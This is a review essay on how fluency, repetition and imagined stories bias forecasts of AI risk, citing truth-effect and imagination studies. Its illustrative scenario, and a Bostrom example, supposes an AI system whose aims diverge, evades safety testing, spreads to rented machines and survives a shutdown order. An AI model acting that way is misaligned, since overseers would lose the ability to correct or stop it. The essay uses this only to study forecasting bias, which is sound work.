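# Fluency and narrative familiarity as biases in forecasting AI risk

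## How a story can change a probability estimate

Fluency and narrative familiarity can each change how probable a claim seems. Fluency, short for processing fluency, is how easy something feels to read, recall or picture. Narrative familiarity is the sense of having met a story before. Both matter for forecasts of risk from artificial intelligence (AI) because many people first meet the idea of an AI catastrophe in a film, a novel or a news report that borrows from one. The forecast is biased if the story makes the catastrophe seem more or less likely than the reasons for expecting it warrant.

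### What the forecaster has to estimate

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report a tournament that asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people who had forecast unusually accurately in earlier scored tournaments) how likely various threats to humanity were, and why. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. Although the participants discussed their forecasts for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, neither group changed its estimates much.

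Each of those answers was a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. A weather forecaster can check credences against thousands of past days, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has no past cases to count, and the outcome may be decades away. In *Existential Risks*, a philosopher's survey of ways humanity might end, Bostrom (2002) notes that betting on human extinction would be foolish because nobody could collect. He also points out that a risk can be worth taking seriously even if it later turns out that nothing could have happened. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but some credence was reasonable given what they knew at the time. A credence should therefore be judged by the evidence available when the person forms it.

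Percentages are an awkward scale for small credences. Going from 50% to 55% and going from 5% to 10% both add five points, yet only the move from 5% to 10% doubles the risk. Log-odds deal with this. A credence of 5% amounts to odds of 1 to 19, and its log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ −2.94

In log-odds, 10% is about −2.20 and 50% is zero. The step from 5% to 10% is about 0.75, while the step from 50% to 55% is only 0.20. Log-odds also suit the way evidence should change an estimate, because under Bayes' theorem a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to them, equal to the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Rising from 5% to 10% is the right response to evidence that is about 2.1 times as probable if the threat is real as if it is not. If a change of wording alone produces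 the same rise, the reader has treated the wording as evidence of that strength.

### One argument in two versions

Take as an example the loss of human control over a highly capable AI system by 2040. Stated barely, the threat scenario (a described sequence of events by which AI leads to serious harm) consists of four claims:

1. A developer builds such a system.
2. The system's aims diverge from those its makers intended.
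3. The makers' safeguards miss the divergence.
4. People cannot regain control.

The argument structure is what remains when the wording drops away: the claims a conclusion rests on, and how they depend on one another. Here each claim presupposes the ones before it, so the credence in all four is a product:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Multiplying invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 gives 0.048, just under 5%. AI developers already encounter arguments of this form in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses one whose numbered claims include a promise to take the system offline within a day if the main safety claim becomes false. To assign a probability to that promise being kept, an evaluator has to forecast whether executives would really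 accept the losses from doing so.

The same four claims also fit into a story:

> In the spring of 2038 a company switches on a system that runs its laboratories better than any of its staff can. The engineers meant it to look for new medicines, but training has instead given it the aim of keeping its experiments going. Ingrid, on the safety team, spends three weeks with the test results, finds nothing wrong and signs the release form. By November the system is running on rented machines in nine countries. When the order to shut it down finally comes, Ingrid pulls the main switch in the server hall and the fans go quiet. Her phone shows the experiments still running, and nobody ever manages to stop them.

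Ingrid, the fans and the nine countries give no reason to think the four claims are true. Events are very unlikely to unfold in exactly this way, but the reader is still estimating the probability that all four claims hold by 2040. Someone who had already thought the claims through and arrived at 4.8% should keep that estimate after reading the story. Bostrom's survey contains a real example of a general claim followed by a story. He first states that the makers of a superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. A few lines later, he describes a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

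### Familiarity, knowledge and ease

Fluency covers more than ease of reading. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* includes the ease of perceiving, categorizing, recalling, imagining and deciding. It separates perceptual fluency, the ease of recognizing a stimulus, from conceptual fluency, the ease of processing its meaning. Clear print would increase perceptual fluency, and a familiar plot conceptual fluency. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) note that people judge statements they read easily to be true, and instances that come easily to mind to be likely and frequent.

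Felt familiarity is the sense of having met an idea before, while prior knowledge is acquaintance with the arguments and evidence for it. A reader who has seen a dozen films about rebellious machines has plenty of felt familiarity but perhaps no prior knowledge, and may find it hard to tell the two apart. In the four experiments of *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024), 773 participants said whether they had known various trivia statements before taking part. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports in *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* that repetition during the experiment led people to falsely remember having known the statements beforehand. In a survey of AI risk, "How familiar are you with the arguments?" is therefore a poor measure of prior knowledge, and a few questions about what the arguments claim would be a better one.

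Psychological theories also distinguish ease from knowledge. *Judging Truth* attributes truth judgments to feelings such as ease, facts retrieved from memory, and a general readiness to accept what one hears because most claims are true. The illusory truth effect is the rise in a statement's perceived truth caused by repetition alone. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) model this effect with separate parameters for knowledge and repetition. They caution that the repetition parameter may reflect recognition or coherence as well as ease.

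Relying on ease is often sensible. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend it with Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) P(true) / [P(fluent | true) P(true) + P(fluent | false) P(false)]

They consider only statements a person has encountered before, and assume that prior exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent. The fluency terms then cancel, so the probability that a fluent statement is true is P(true), the share of truths among the statements the person has encountered. If that share is above one half, accepting fluent statements beats guessing. If 90% of the statements are true, and the person accepts 60% of them regardless of truth and rejects the rest, the person is right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time.

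One reason to expect a high share is that speakers mostly try to say what they believe. Another is that a pyramid has only one true height, so the true figure should be repeated more often than any one false figure. True claims also have to be consistent with one another, and Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which people processed coherent sets of words more easily than incoherent ones, even without noticing the coherence. If true and coherent claims are generally easier to process, ease is some evidence of truth beyond the fact that a person has met the claim before.

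How far this defence extends to AI scenarios depends on where the familiar ones came from. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* notes that advertisers can repeat a misleading claim until prior exposure stops being a sign of truth. Screenwriters aren't trying to deceive anyone, but they don't choose plots for their probability either. The defence also depends on the starting probability. Reber and Unkelbach reproduce a reviewer's calculation over all possible statements, which assumes that one in a thousand is true, that a third of the true ones are fluent, and that only one in a thousand of the false ones is. A fluent statement then has about a one in four chance of being true. Fluency has raised the probability 250-fold, but the statement is still probably false. A detailed scenario about 2040 is probably closer to this case than to the pyramid.

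People can sometimes correct for the source of a feeling. Reber and Unkelbach describe research in which recognizing a city's name was a fair guide to its population, because newspapers write more about big cities. People discounted this cue when they knew the city was famous for another reason, as with Chernobyl. Machine uprisings are familiar from stories, and whether readers discount that familiarity in the same way is an empirical question.

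### Where the worry came from

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described how people judge the frequency or probability of something by how easily instances or associations come to mind, a habit they named the availability heuristic. They thought ease of recall was a generally valid clue, since frequent events are easier to recall than rare ones, but expected it to fail when something other than frequency made recall easy. In one study, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words are easier to search for by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third.

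All ten of Tversky and Kahneman's studies dealt with countable quantities. For events too unusual to have a relevant history, they conjectured that people construct scenarios leading from the present to the event, and consider it very unlikely if no reasonable scenario comes to mind. They suggested that one especially compelling scenario can make the event appear probable and also make it harder to think of others. They supposed that many readers had felt an accidental nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film that vividly portrayed one. Their conjecture closely resembles the worry about AI stories, but they ran no experiment to test it.

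Bostrom argued that if television, films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should suspect ourselves of overestimating scenarios that make for a good story, because those will seem more familiar and more "real". He called this the good-story bias. Correcting for it means lowering credence in dramatic hypotheses and raising it in boring ones, including dull catastrophes that nobody tells stories about, and he thought the estimate of total risk might rise as a result. Bostrom kept the argument conditional, described the psychology of risk perception as "an active but rather messy field", and did not try to say how large the bias was.

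In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses anchoring as well as availability. He cites an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw a 15 and 45% among those who saw a 65, although everyone had watched the number come from an apparently random device. Yudkowsky asks what effect a whole book or television show might have if a single number can do this. He observed that journalists brought up the *Terminator* films in articles about AI as if they were an illustrative historical case, and called the error "generalization from fictional evidence". His extension of the wheel result to fiction is an analogy,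 and he noted that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks yet existed.

It is unclear whether these biases raise or lower estimates of AI risk overall. Yudkowsky's list includes several pressures towards complacency: nobody remembers an extinction, films usually end with the world saved, and a detailed reassurance can be as seductive as a detailed threat. Davies and Roy-Stang, who extend his list to advanced AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), also expect effects in both directions. Films about killer robots and repeated headlines about doom might make AI seem dangerous, while cheerful films and companies' repeated assurances that they have tested their products might make it seem safe. Their paper is a literature review that proposes experiments to test for these effects.

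So many biases can raise or lower an estimate that anyone can find one to explain away an opponent's number. Yudkowsky warns against doing this. A critic may be right that a novel about an asteroid strike is overwrought, but estimating the annual chance of a strike requires astronomy.

### Looking for bias when the truth is unknown

Nobody can measure how far a forecaster's estimate is from the true probability of losing control of AI by 2040. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged the same problem for unique events in general, but argued that heuristics still bias judgment "in knowable ways". Three tests for such bias do not require the true probability.

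One test of a person's probabilities is whether they are coherent. Someone who accepts the values 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the four steps is committed to 4.8% for the whole. If the same person reads the story about Ingrid and gives 15% to the same four claims all being true, at least one of the answers has to change. The arithmetic doesn't show which. The story may have inflated the 15%, or it may have exposed a step that the person had set too low. Making the numbers coherent also doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

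Another test is to change something that carries no evidence and see whether the credence changes. Schmidt and Heck give an example from research on framing, in which people more often accept that 20% of marriages end in divorce within ten years than that 80% last ten years or longer, though the figures are equivalent. For AI risk, a researcher could give the bare claims to one random group and the story to another, ask both the same question, and compare their average log-odds. The difference would be the presentation effect, the change in credence when the same argument is told differently. It is hard to ensure that both groups get the same argument. A reader who had never imagined how a system could survive a shutdown order learns something from the rented machines in the story, and may be right to update, so the bare version would have to mention that route too. Even a clean result would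 not show which group's estimate was closer to the truth.

The remaining test is to measure error on similar questions that have since resolved. Yudkowsky cites a study in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. Out of 1,000 answers, 426 fell outside the ranges, when about 20 should have. Far fewer questions about AI have resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute of the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes. One asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the domain experts 8.6%.

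Both groups underestimated AI progress. But a mathematics medal is relevant at most to the first claim of the running example, that somebody builds a highly capable system. It has little bearing on the system's aims, the safeguards or the chance of regaining control. The Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

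## Repetition and ease of processing

Repeating a statement is one of the simplest ways to test whether people's belief in it changes without new evidence. Psychologists first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977, and most later experiments have used a similar design.

### The standard experiment

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran an unusually large version of the repetition experiment. They collected trivia that most people would not know, such as the fact that the area between the eyebrows is called the glabella. A pilot group rated 240 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), and the researchers kept the 64 true and 64 false ones with average ratings nearest the middle. Participants first read half of these 128 statements and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sport, without being asked whether it was true. They then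 rated the truth of 32 statements, 16 they had read and 16 new, and rated further sets of 32 a day, a week and a month later. Each statement was old for some participants and new for others, so a difference between old and new ratings cannot come from the statements themselves.

The analysis covered 567 people. New statements averaged about 4.1 at every session. Repeated statements averaged 4.80 immediately after the exposure phase, 0.68 above new ones, and the gap shrank to 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. About 85% of participants rated repeated statements higher overall. Henderson and colleagues also report these effects in log-odds, but these refer to the odds of choosing a higher point on the rating scale, so they can't be used as changes in credence.

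### Misplaced ease and links in memory

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, describe two compatible explanations of the effect. The more common one is that an earlier reading makes a statement easier to process, and the reader mistakes that ease for a sign of truth. As Reber and Unkelbach argue, ease often is a sign of truth, but in these experiments it comes from the experimenter's choice of which statements to repeat. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect reversed when participants came to associate ease with falsehood.

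The other explanation, the referential theory, holds that a statement seems true when the things it refers to fit together in memory. Reading that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days activates the reader's ideas of giraffes, pregnancy and that length of time, and strengthens the links between them, so the ideas fit together better on a second reading. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, treat ease of processing as a result of these links.

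If ease of processing depends on memory, the effect of repetition should fade with time, as Henderson and colleagues found. Their results fit less well with the idea that people discount ease when its source is obvious, as people did with the fame of Chernobyl. The source should have been most obvious right after the exposure phase, but the effect was largest then.

Familiarity with a sentence may not explain everything, however. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, showed people false premises in a true/false quiz and later tested the premises' implications using different statements. One premise, that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, implies that the shuttle Columbia did not break up over Texas in 2003, though it did. After seeing such premises, people were somewhat less inclined to accept true statements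 that the premises contradicted, whereas familiarity with the topic should have made them more inclined to accept them.

The evidence for this effect was weak in the first experiment, where the 95% interval extended down to zero, and clearer in the second. The main test in the first experiment also showed no illusory truth effect for the premises, perhaps because the quiz had made people judge the premises when they first saw them. If the result holds up, repeating one step of an argument could change belief in the others. Someone who keeps hearing that advanced AI systems will resist being switched off might become more confident that people could not regain control of such a system, without having heard that conclusion stated.

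### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Small studies had reported larger effects than big ones, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished. After a correction for this, g was 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

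The exact figure is uncertain. Many papers did not report statistics needed for the calculation, so the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values Ye and colleagues filled in. They also warn that their correction becomes less accurate when studies differ as much as these do. But the evidence that repetition raises truth ratings at all is strong.

A standardized effect size such as g can make it hard to see how little the ratings move. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) tested 296 American adults, with the main hypothesis and analysis fixed in advance. It used 36 conspiracy claims and 36 false trivia statements, matched for how believable pilot groups had found them. For example, the claim that vaccines contain tiny devices for mind control experiments was paired with the claim that a hurricane is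 a cyclone over land. Participants rated how interesting half of the statements were, then immediately rated the truth of all 72 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Repetition raised the average rating of the conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91, and that of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. Each participant saw 18 repeated conspiracy claims, so a rise of 0.08 is the same as if each had rated one or two of them a single point higher and the rest the same. All four averages were on the false side of the scale's midpoint, 3.5.

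In an earlier experiment, the effect was about four times as large for trivia as for conspiracy claims, but people initially found those conspiracy claims less believable. With matched statements, Bowes and Fazio found no significant difference in the main analysis. They had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed, so there may be a modest difference. Still, repetition evidently increases belief in claims far more contentious than trivia, which is some reason to expect it to do the same for claims about AI.

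### What makes it larger or smaller

Ye and colleagues also found a larger average effect for trivia and other plain statements (g = 0.41) than for news headlines (g = 0.17). Researchers often choose trivia because people are unsure whether it is true, but many of the headline studies did not select for uncertainty. People may also read social media posts more warily. The headline result is probably more relevant to someone who learns about AI risk through the news.

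The effect of repetition depended heavily on what people did when they first saw a statement. It averaged 0.47 when they simply read or listened, 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, and 0.10 when they had to judge whether the statement was true, though the interval for the 0.10 figure includes zero. The protection from judging truth seems to wear off after about two days, according to experiments that Ye and colleagues cite. A person watching a film about a rebellious machine seldom judges whether it could happen, so watching the film resembles the conditions in which the effect was large.

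General warnings that some statements would be false had no reliable benefit. The average effect was 0.34 when people were warned before the exposure phase and 0.44 when they were not, but this difference was not significant. For warnings before the test phase, the average was 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without. Many papers did not report whether they warned participants, so these comparisons leave out a lot of the data.

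Signals that a particular statement was false worked much better. With these signals, the average effect was −0.18, meaning people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Corrections after the exposure phase produced the strongest reversals, while labelling statements as false left the effect near zero. The averages for corrections and labels each rest on seven effects or fewer. Knowing that a film is fiction is a vaguer signal than any of these, because a screenwriter can put true claims into an invented plot.

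The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones, and it did not depend on the proportion of true statements in an experiment. Reber and Unkelbach's defence of relying on ease works when most of what a person has heard is true. People in these experiments apparently relied on ease just as much when more of the statements were false, though they may have had little chance to notice the difference.

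Nearly all of these results come from people who rated repeated and new statements in the same list. Only five of the 366 effects compare a group that rated only repeated statements with a group that rated only new ones. Their average was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with either no effect or one larger than usual. In a mixed list, a repeated statement may stand out as easier to process than its neighbours, but someone who gives a single probability of losing control of AI has no neighbouring statements for comparison. The presentation effect is also a difference between groups, so a g of 0.37 is a poor guide to how large it might be.

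### Many repetitions

Anyone who follows the news about AI has seen some threat scenarios many times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times in a session of about an hour. A week later, they asked them to rate how true statements were, from 1 to 6. The 57 people in the final sample gave new statements an average of 3.64. Statements they had seen once averaged 4.26, those they had seen nine times 4.78, and those they had seen 27 times 4.87. The first showing added 0.62 to the average rating, and the next 26 added 0.61. In another experiment, with 51 people and up to nine showings, ratings levelled off in a similar way. Each experiment started with about 150 people but lost many of them before the final sample.

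If films work the same way, the first one about a machine uprising adds far more to a viewer's belief than the tenth. The total effect would then be hard to measure in an ordinary survey, because nearly everyone already knows the story, and people who have seen ten such films should differ little from people who have seen thirty. Measuring most of the effect would require a comparison with people who have never heard the story.

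Repetition can also arouse suspicion. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which readers read the same claim about microcredit up to seven times within a newspaper interview. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which lowered belief. Campaigners who repeat a warning about AI may arouse the same suspicion, and the repetition may separately dull concern.

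### Claims a reader already doubts

Researchers long assumed that repetition affects belief only when people don't know whether a statement is true. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) questioned this in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* They describe a model in which repetition makes every statement seem truer by the same amount, however plausible it was at first. If people answer "true" only when a statement seems true enough to pass some threshold, repetition would carry many moderately plausible statements past it, but rarely one that started far below. The visible effect would then be largest for moderately plausible statements. An earlier experiment with statements ranging from the absurd to the obvious had found this pattern.

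A hypothetical example shows how strong the pattern can be. Suppose people's sense of a statement's truth follows a bell curve, and repetition raises it by a tenth of a standard deviation. If 50% of people would call the statement true when it is new, 54% would do so when it is repeated. A share of 10% would rise to about 12%, and a share of 1% to about 1.3%.

Those percentages are shares of people, whereas a forecaster gives a credence. The closest counterpart for credences is an equal shift in log-odds. A shift of 0.2, again an invented figure, would have these results:

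| Credence before | Credence after | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.2 | 22% |
| 10% | 12% | 2 | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 5 | 10% |

The truth-rating experiments do not test whether repetition shifts all credences equally in log-odds. If it does, a reader who starts at 1% could raise their estimate by more than a fifth and still give the same answer in a survey that accepts only whole percentages. That increase could matter a good deal if the outcome is human extinction, but a researcher who compared only percentage points might wrongly conclude that sceptics are immune to repetition.

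Lacassagne and colleagues tested whether repetition makes even very implausible statements seem truer, using a finer scale and more repetition. They showed 232 participants statements such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs." Each participant saw half of the 16 statements five times, then rated all 16 from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). New statements averaged −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21, though 19% of participants showed no difference and 28% rated the repeated statements lower. On a scale from 0 to 100, these averages would be 6.4 and 8.8, but they shouldn't be read as probabilities because participants were only asked to rate how true each statement seemed.

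Lacassagne and colleagues report that repetition also raises belief in statements that contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. In two of the experiments they discuss, researchers compared a model in which people rely on ease of processing only when they lack knowledge with one in which people use knowledge only when they have no feeling of ease or have discounted it. The second model fitted the answers better. A person can therefore know a good objection to a scenario and still not use it when the scenario feels familiar.

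Some people hold firm opinions about AI risk, as they do about climate change, which may be the closest comparison. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. Participants saw claims typical of climate scientists and of climate sceptics, did unrelated tasks for 15 minutes, and then rated the truth of claims from 1 to 6. Among people who accepted climate science, seeing sceptical claims once before raised their average rating from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second. Ratings of the scientists' claims also rose. Even the 36 people in the most worried group, labelled "Alarmed" on the survey scale, rated sceptical claims higher with repetition (3.50) than without it (2.97).

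These shifts are several times larger than those Bowes and Fazio found, and the reason is unclear. The second climate experiment used only four sceptical claims, so each person's result depends on two repeated claims and two new ones. Jiang and colleagues also excluded 77 of its 197 respondents, mostly for failing a check meant to catch bots. The direction of the result is more dependable than its size, and it suggests that repetition could push people towards either side of the AI debate, as Davies and Roy-Stang expect.

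### How well people judge their own susceptibility

People tend to expect repetition to affect other people's judgments of truth more than their own, so a forecaster might believe that films and headlines affect only others. Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2023), in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, asked people to imagine a standard experiment and predict what percentage of the repeated and of the new statements they would call true, and what percentage another participant would. Across three experiments, people who started by predicting for themselves expected a gap of about 4 percentage points between repeated and new statements, compared with about 13 among those who started by predicting for someone else.

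In the third experiment, 203 people predicted how much repetition would affect their own answers and other people's, then did a real truth-rating task two days later. Repetition affected the answers more than they had predicted in both cases. They underestimated the effect more for themselves than for others in the main analysis, but this difference narrowly missed significance when the researchers compared each person with another drawn at random. People's predictions about themselves were almost unrelated to how strongly repetition affected them, with a correlation of 0.05.

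That low correlation may partly reflect noisy measurement. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, point out that studies disagree about who is most susceptible, and suspect that many measured each person's effect too crudely. They give a formula for the reliability of such a measurement, which is the correlation to expect between two runs of the same experiment on the same people:

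reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Here L is the number of repeated statements each person rates, along with an equal number of new ones, and γ is the spread of real differences between people divided by the noise in a single rating. Mattavelli and colleagues used 20 repeated and 20 new statements. If γ were 0.2, an illustrative value, the reliability would be about 0.29, and even participants' true susceptibility would correlate only about 0.53 with the measured effects. A correlation of 0.05 is far below that, but it is compatible with a little self-knowledge.

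Expertise in judging claims does not seem to remove the effect either. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite evidence that repetition influences even professional fact-checkers. So when people who forecast AI risk say that familiar stories have not influenced them, their word is weak evidence.

### Print, speech and names

Repetition is only one way to make a claim easier to process. Hassan and Barber cite studies in which people rated statements as truer when the type was easy to read or the speech easy to understand. These results support the fluency explanation because the effect occurred without repetition.

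The evidence on pronunciation is weaker. Song and Schwarz (2009) reported that people judged invented food additives to be riskier when their names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka (2017) found that the effect did not generalize to new names, so it may have depended on the names in the original study. Even if the effect is real, it does not imply that an easily read warning about AI makes AI seem safer, because ease of reading could also make the warning more believable and so make AI seem more dangerous.

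### From truth ratings to forecasts

Ye and colleagues pooled experiments that asked whether statements were true, and left out studies that asked about belief or agreement. The statements were mainly trivia, with some headlines, opinions and marketing claims. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has to give a probability for something that has not happened, so applying findings about truth ratings to such forecasts is an inference.

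Two findings make the inference reasonable. The effect is easiest to see when people are unsure of the answer, as most people are about AI in 2040. It also appears when a statement's meaning is repeated in different words. The average of the 16 effects from studies that did this was 0.63, which was not significantly different from the 0.36 for exact repetition. News reports about the loss of control of AI could therefore reinforce one another without sharing a sentence. It is less clear whether two films about different machines with different motives repeat the same claim, since the referential theory requires the meaning to stay the same.

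Other findings suggest a smaller effect on forecasts. When people judged the truth of statements on first seeing them, the effect of repetition nearly disappeared, at least for a time, and a careful forecaster judges scenarios while reading them. The effect of seeing a statement once also shrank to 0.14 points on a seven-point scale within a month, and someone may be asked for a forecast years after seeing a film. A direct test would show people a set of forecasts, later ask them for the probabilities of those and some new ones, and compare the answers in log-odds.

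## Imagining an event and being absorbed in a story

A film about a machine uprising repeats the claim that machines could rebel, but it also lets viewers watch the rebellion happen. Psychologists have studied how such experiences affect belief in two largely separate ways. Some ask people to imagine an event and then judge how likely it is. Others measure how absorbed people become in a story and whether they agree with its message afterward, but seldom ask them for a probability.

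### Imagining an outcome before predicting it

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning, and others Gerald Ford. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory, although the exercise gave them no information about either candidate. Because everyone imagined a result, the difference can't come from the act of imagining itself, and it doesn't show which group's expectations changed, or by how much.

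In Carroll's other experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect. Teams earn these invitations mainly by winning, so the students seem to have changed their bowl predictions without changing the predicted record those should be based on. The reader who gives the story about Ingrid a probability of 15%, when their estimates for its four steps imply 4.8%, is inconsistent in the same way.

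Explaining a hypothetical event also makes it seem more likely. Earlier researchers had attributed this to the causal connections that people construct when they explain something. Carroll suspected a simpler cause, the availability heuristic, because explaining an event makes it easier to imagine. Some students in both experiments had to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions didn't differ from those of students who only imagined it. This fits Carroll's account but doesn't prove it, because people who imagine a victory may explain it to themselves without being told to.

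The two accounts have different implications for a forecast of AI risk. Someone who works out a causal route from a flawed safety test to a catastrophe may have found a reason to raise their estimate, but merely forming a clear picture of the catastrophe doesn't provide one.

Several experiments extended the finding to people's own lives. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012), a chapter on research first published in 1985, describes one by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982). People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when later offered it. Subscribing is weaker evidence that beliefs changed, since imagining the benefits of a service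 may just make people want it.

A similar problem affects predictions of one's own behaviour. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, cite research by Anderson in which people who more often imagined doing something, such as donating blood, thought they were more likely to do it. They could have been right, because imagining a donation may help a person decide to make one. But a student who imagines Carter winning has almost no influence over the election, so Carroll's first experiment is the closer parallel to a forecast about AI.

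### When an event is hard to picture

Sherman and colleagues told participants about an invented disease with symptoms that were either easy or hard to picture. Imagining the easy symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it less likely. A later experiment with undergraduates again found that imagining symptoms changed how vulnerable people felt to an invented disease.

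Difficulty can also affect judgments based on memory. People who recall many things they do that increase a risk may rate their own danger lower than people who recall only a few rate theirs. Recalling many is harder, and they take the difficulty as a sign that there is little to worry about.

Some steps in an AI threat scenario are much easier to picture than others. Most people can imagine someone pulling the main switch in a server hall. It is harder to imagine training that gives a system an aim its makers didn't intend, because the process has no obvious appearance. A person who tries and fails to picture this step might then consider the whole scenario less likely.

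It is sometimes reasonable to judge an event unlikely because it is hard to imagine. If an experienced engineer searches carefully for a way that a system could survive a shutdown order and finds none, that is some evidence that no such way exists. The same failure by someone with no technical training mostly reflects what they don't know. A film can make the event easy for both of them to imagine by showing a way it could happen, whether or not that way would work.

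Survey instructions can therefore influence the answers. The instruction "Imagine how AI might escape human control, then estimate the probability" might raise the estimates of people who can draw on a film and lower those of people who struggle to think of anything. A researcher who compared only the averages could miss both changes.

### Imagining the same event again

Szpunar and Schacter studied repeated imagining with 30 students. Each student invented 90 events that might happen to them within five years. Each event had to involve a random combination of a person, place and object from the student's own life, and had to be emotionally positive, negative or neutral. The next day, the students imagined half of the events three times, took a ten-minute break, then imagined all 90 once more and rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5.

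*Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) used almost the same procedure for things that had not happened. Students remembered events from their own lives and imagined how each could have turned out better, worse or just differently. One student, who had missed a film because a friend's credit card didn't work, imagined that the card had worked. The analysis covered 30 students and included only alternatives they had not thought of before the experiment.

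The average plausibility ratings moved in opposite directions:

| Imagined event | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive future event | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative future event | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral future event | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Past turning out better | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| Past turning out worse | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| Past turning out differently, equally good | 3.93 | 3.86 |

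Repeatedly imagining emotional future events made them seem more plausible, while the small rise for neutral ones could easily be chance. Repeatedly imagining alternative pasts made them seem less plausible overall, even though events in both experiments became easier to imagine and more detailed. Ease and detail are therefore not enough to make an event seem more plausible.

De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people judge an alternative past by comparing it with what really happened, and notice more differences as they return to it and fill in details. A future event has no true version to compare it with, so on this explanation, thinking repeatedly about an AI catastrophe in 2040 should make it seem more plausible. But readers who know how companies test their systems and shut them down might notice more wrong details each time they return to a story.

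After imagining events once, students rated negative events as less plausible than positive or neutral ones. After imagining them four times, they rated all three kinds as about equally plausible. Szpunar and Schacter also asked 15 of the students what share of their experiences over the next five years would be negative, and the average answer was 18%, against 44% for neutral ones. Repetition had therefore removed a distinction that the students' own expectations seemed to support, although an event's plausibility is not the same as how often events of its kind occur.

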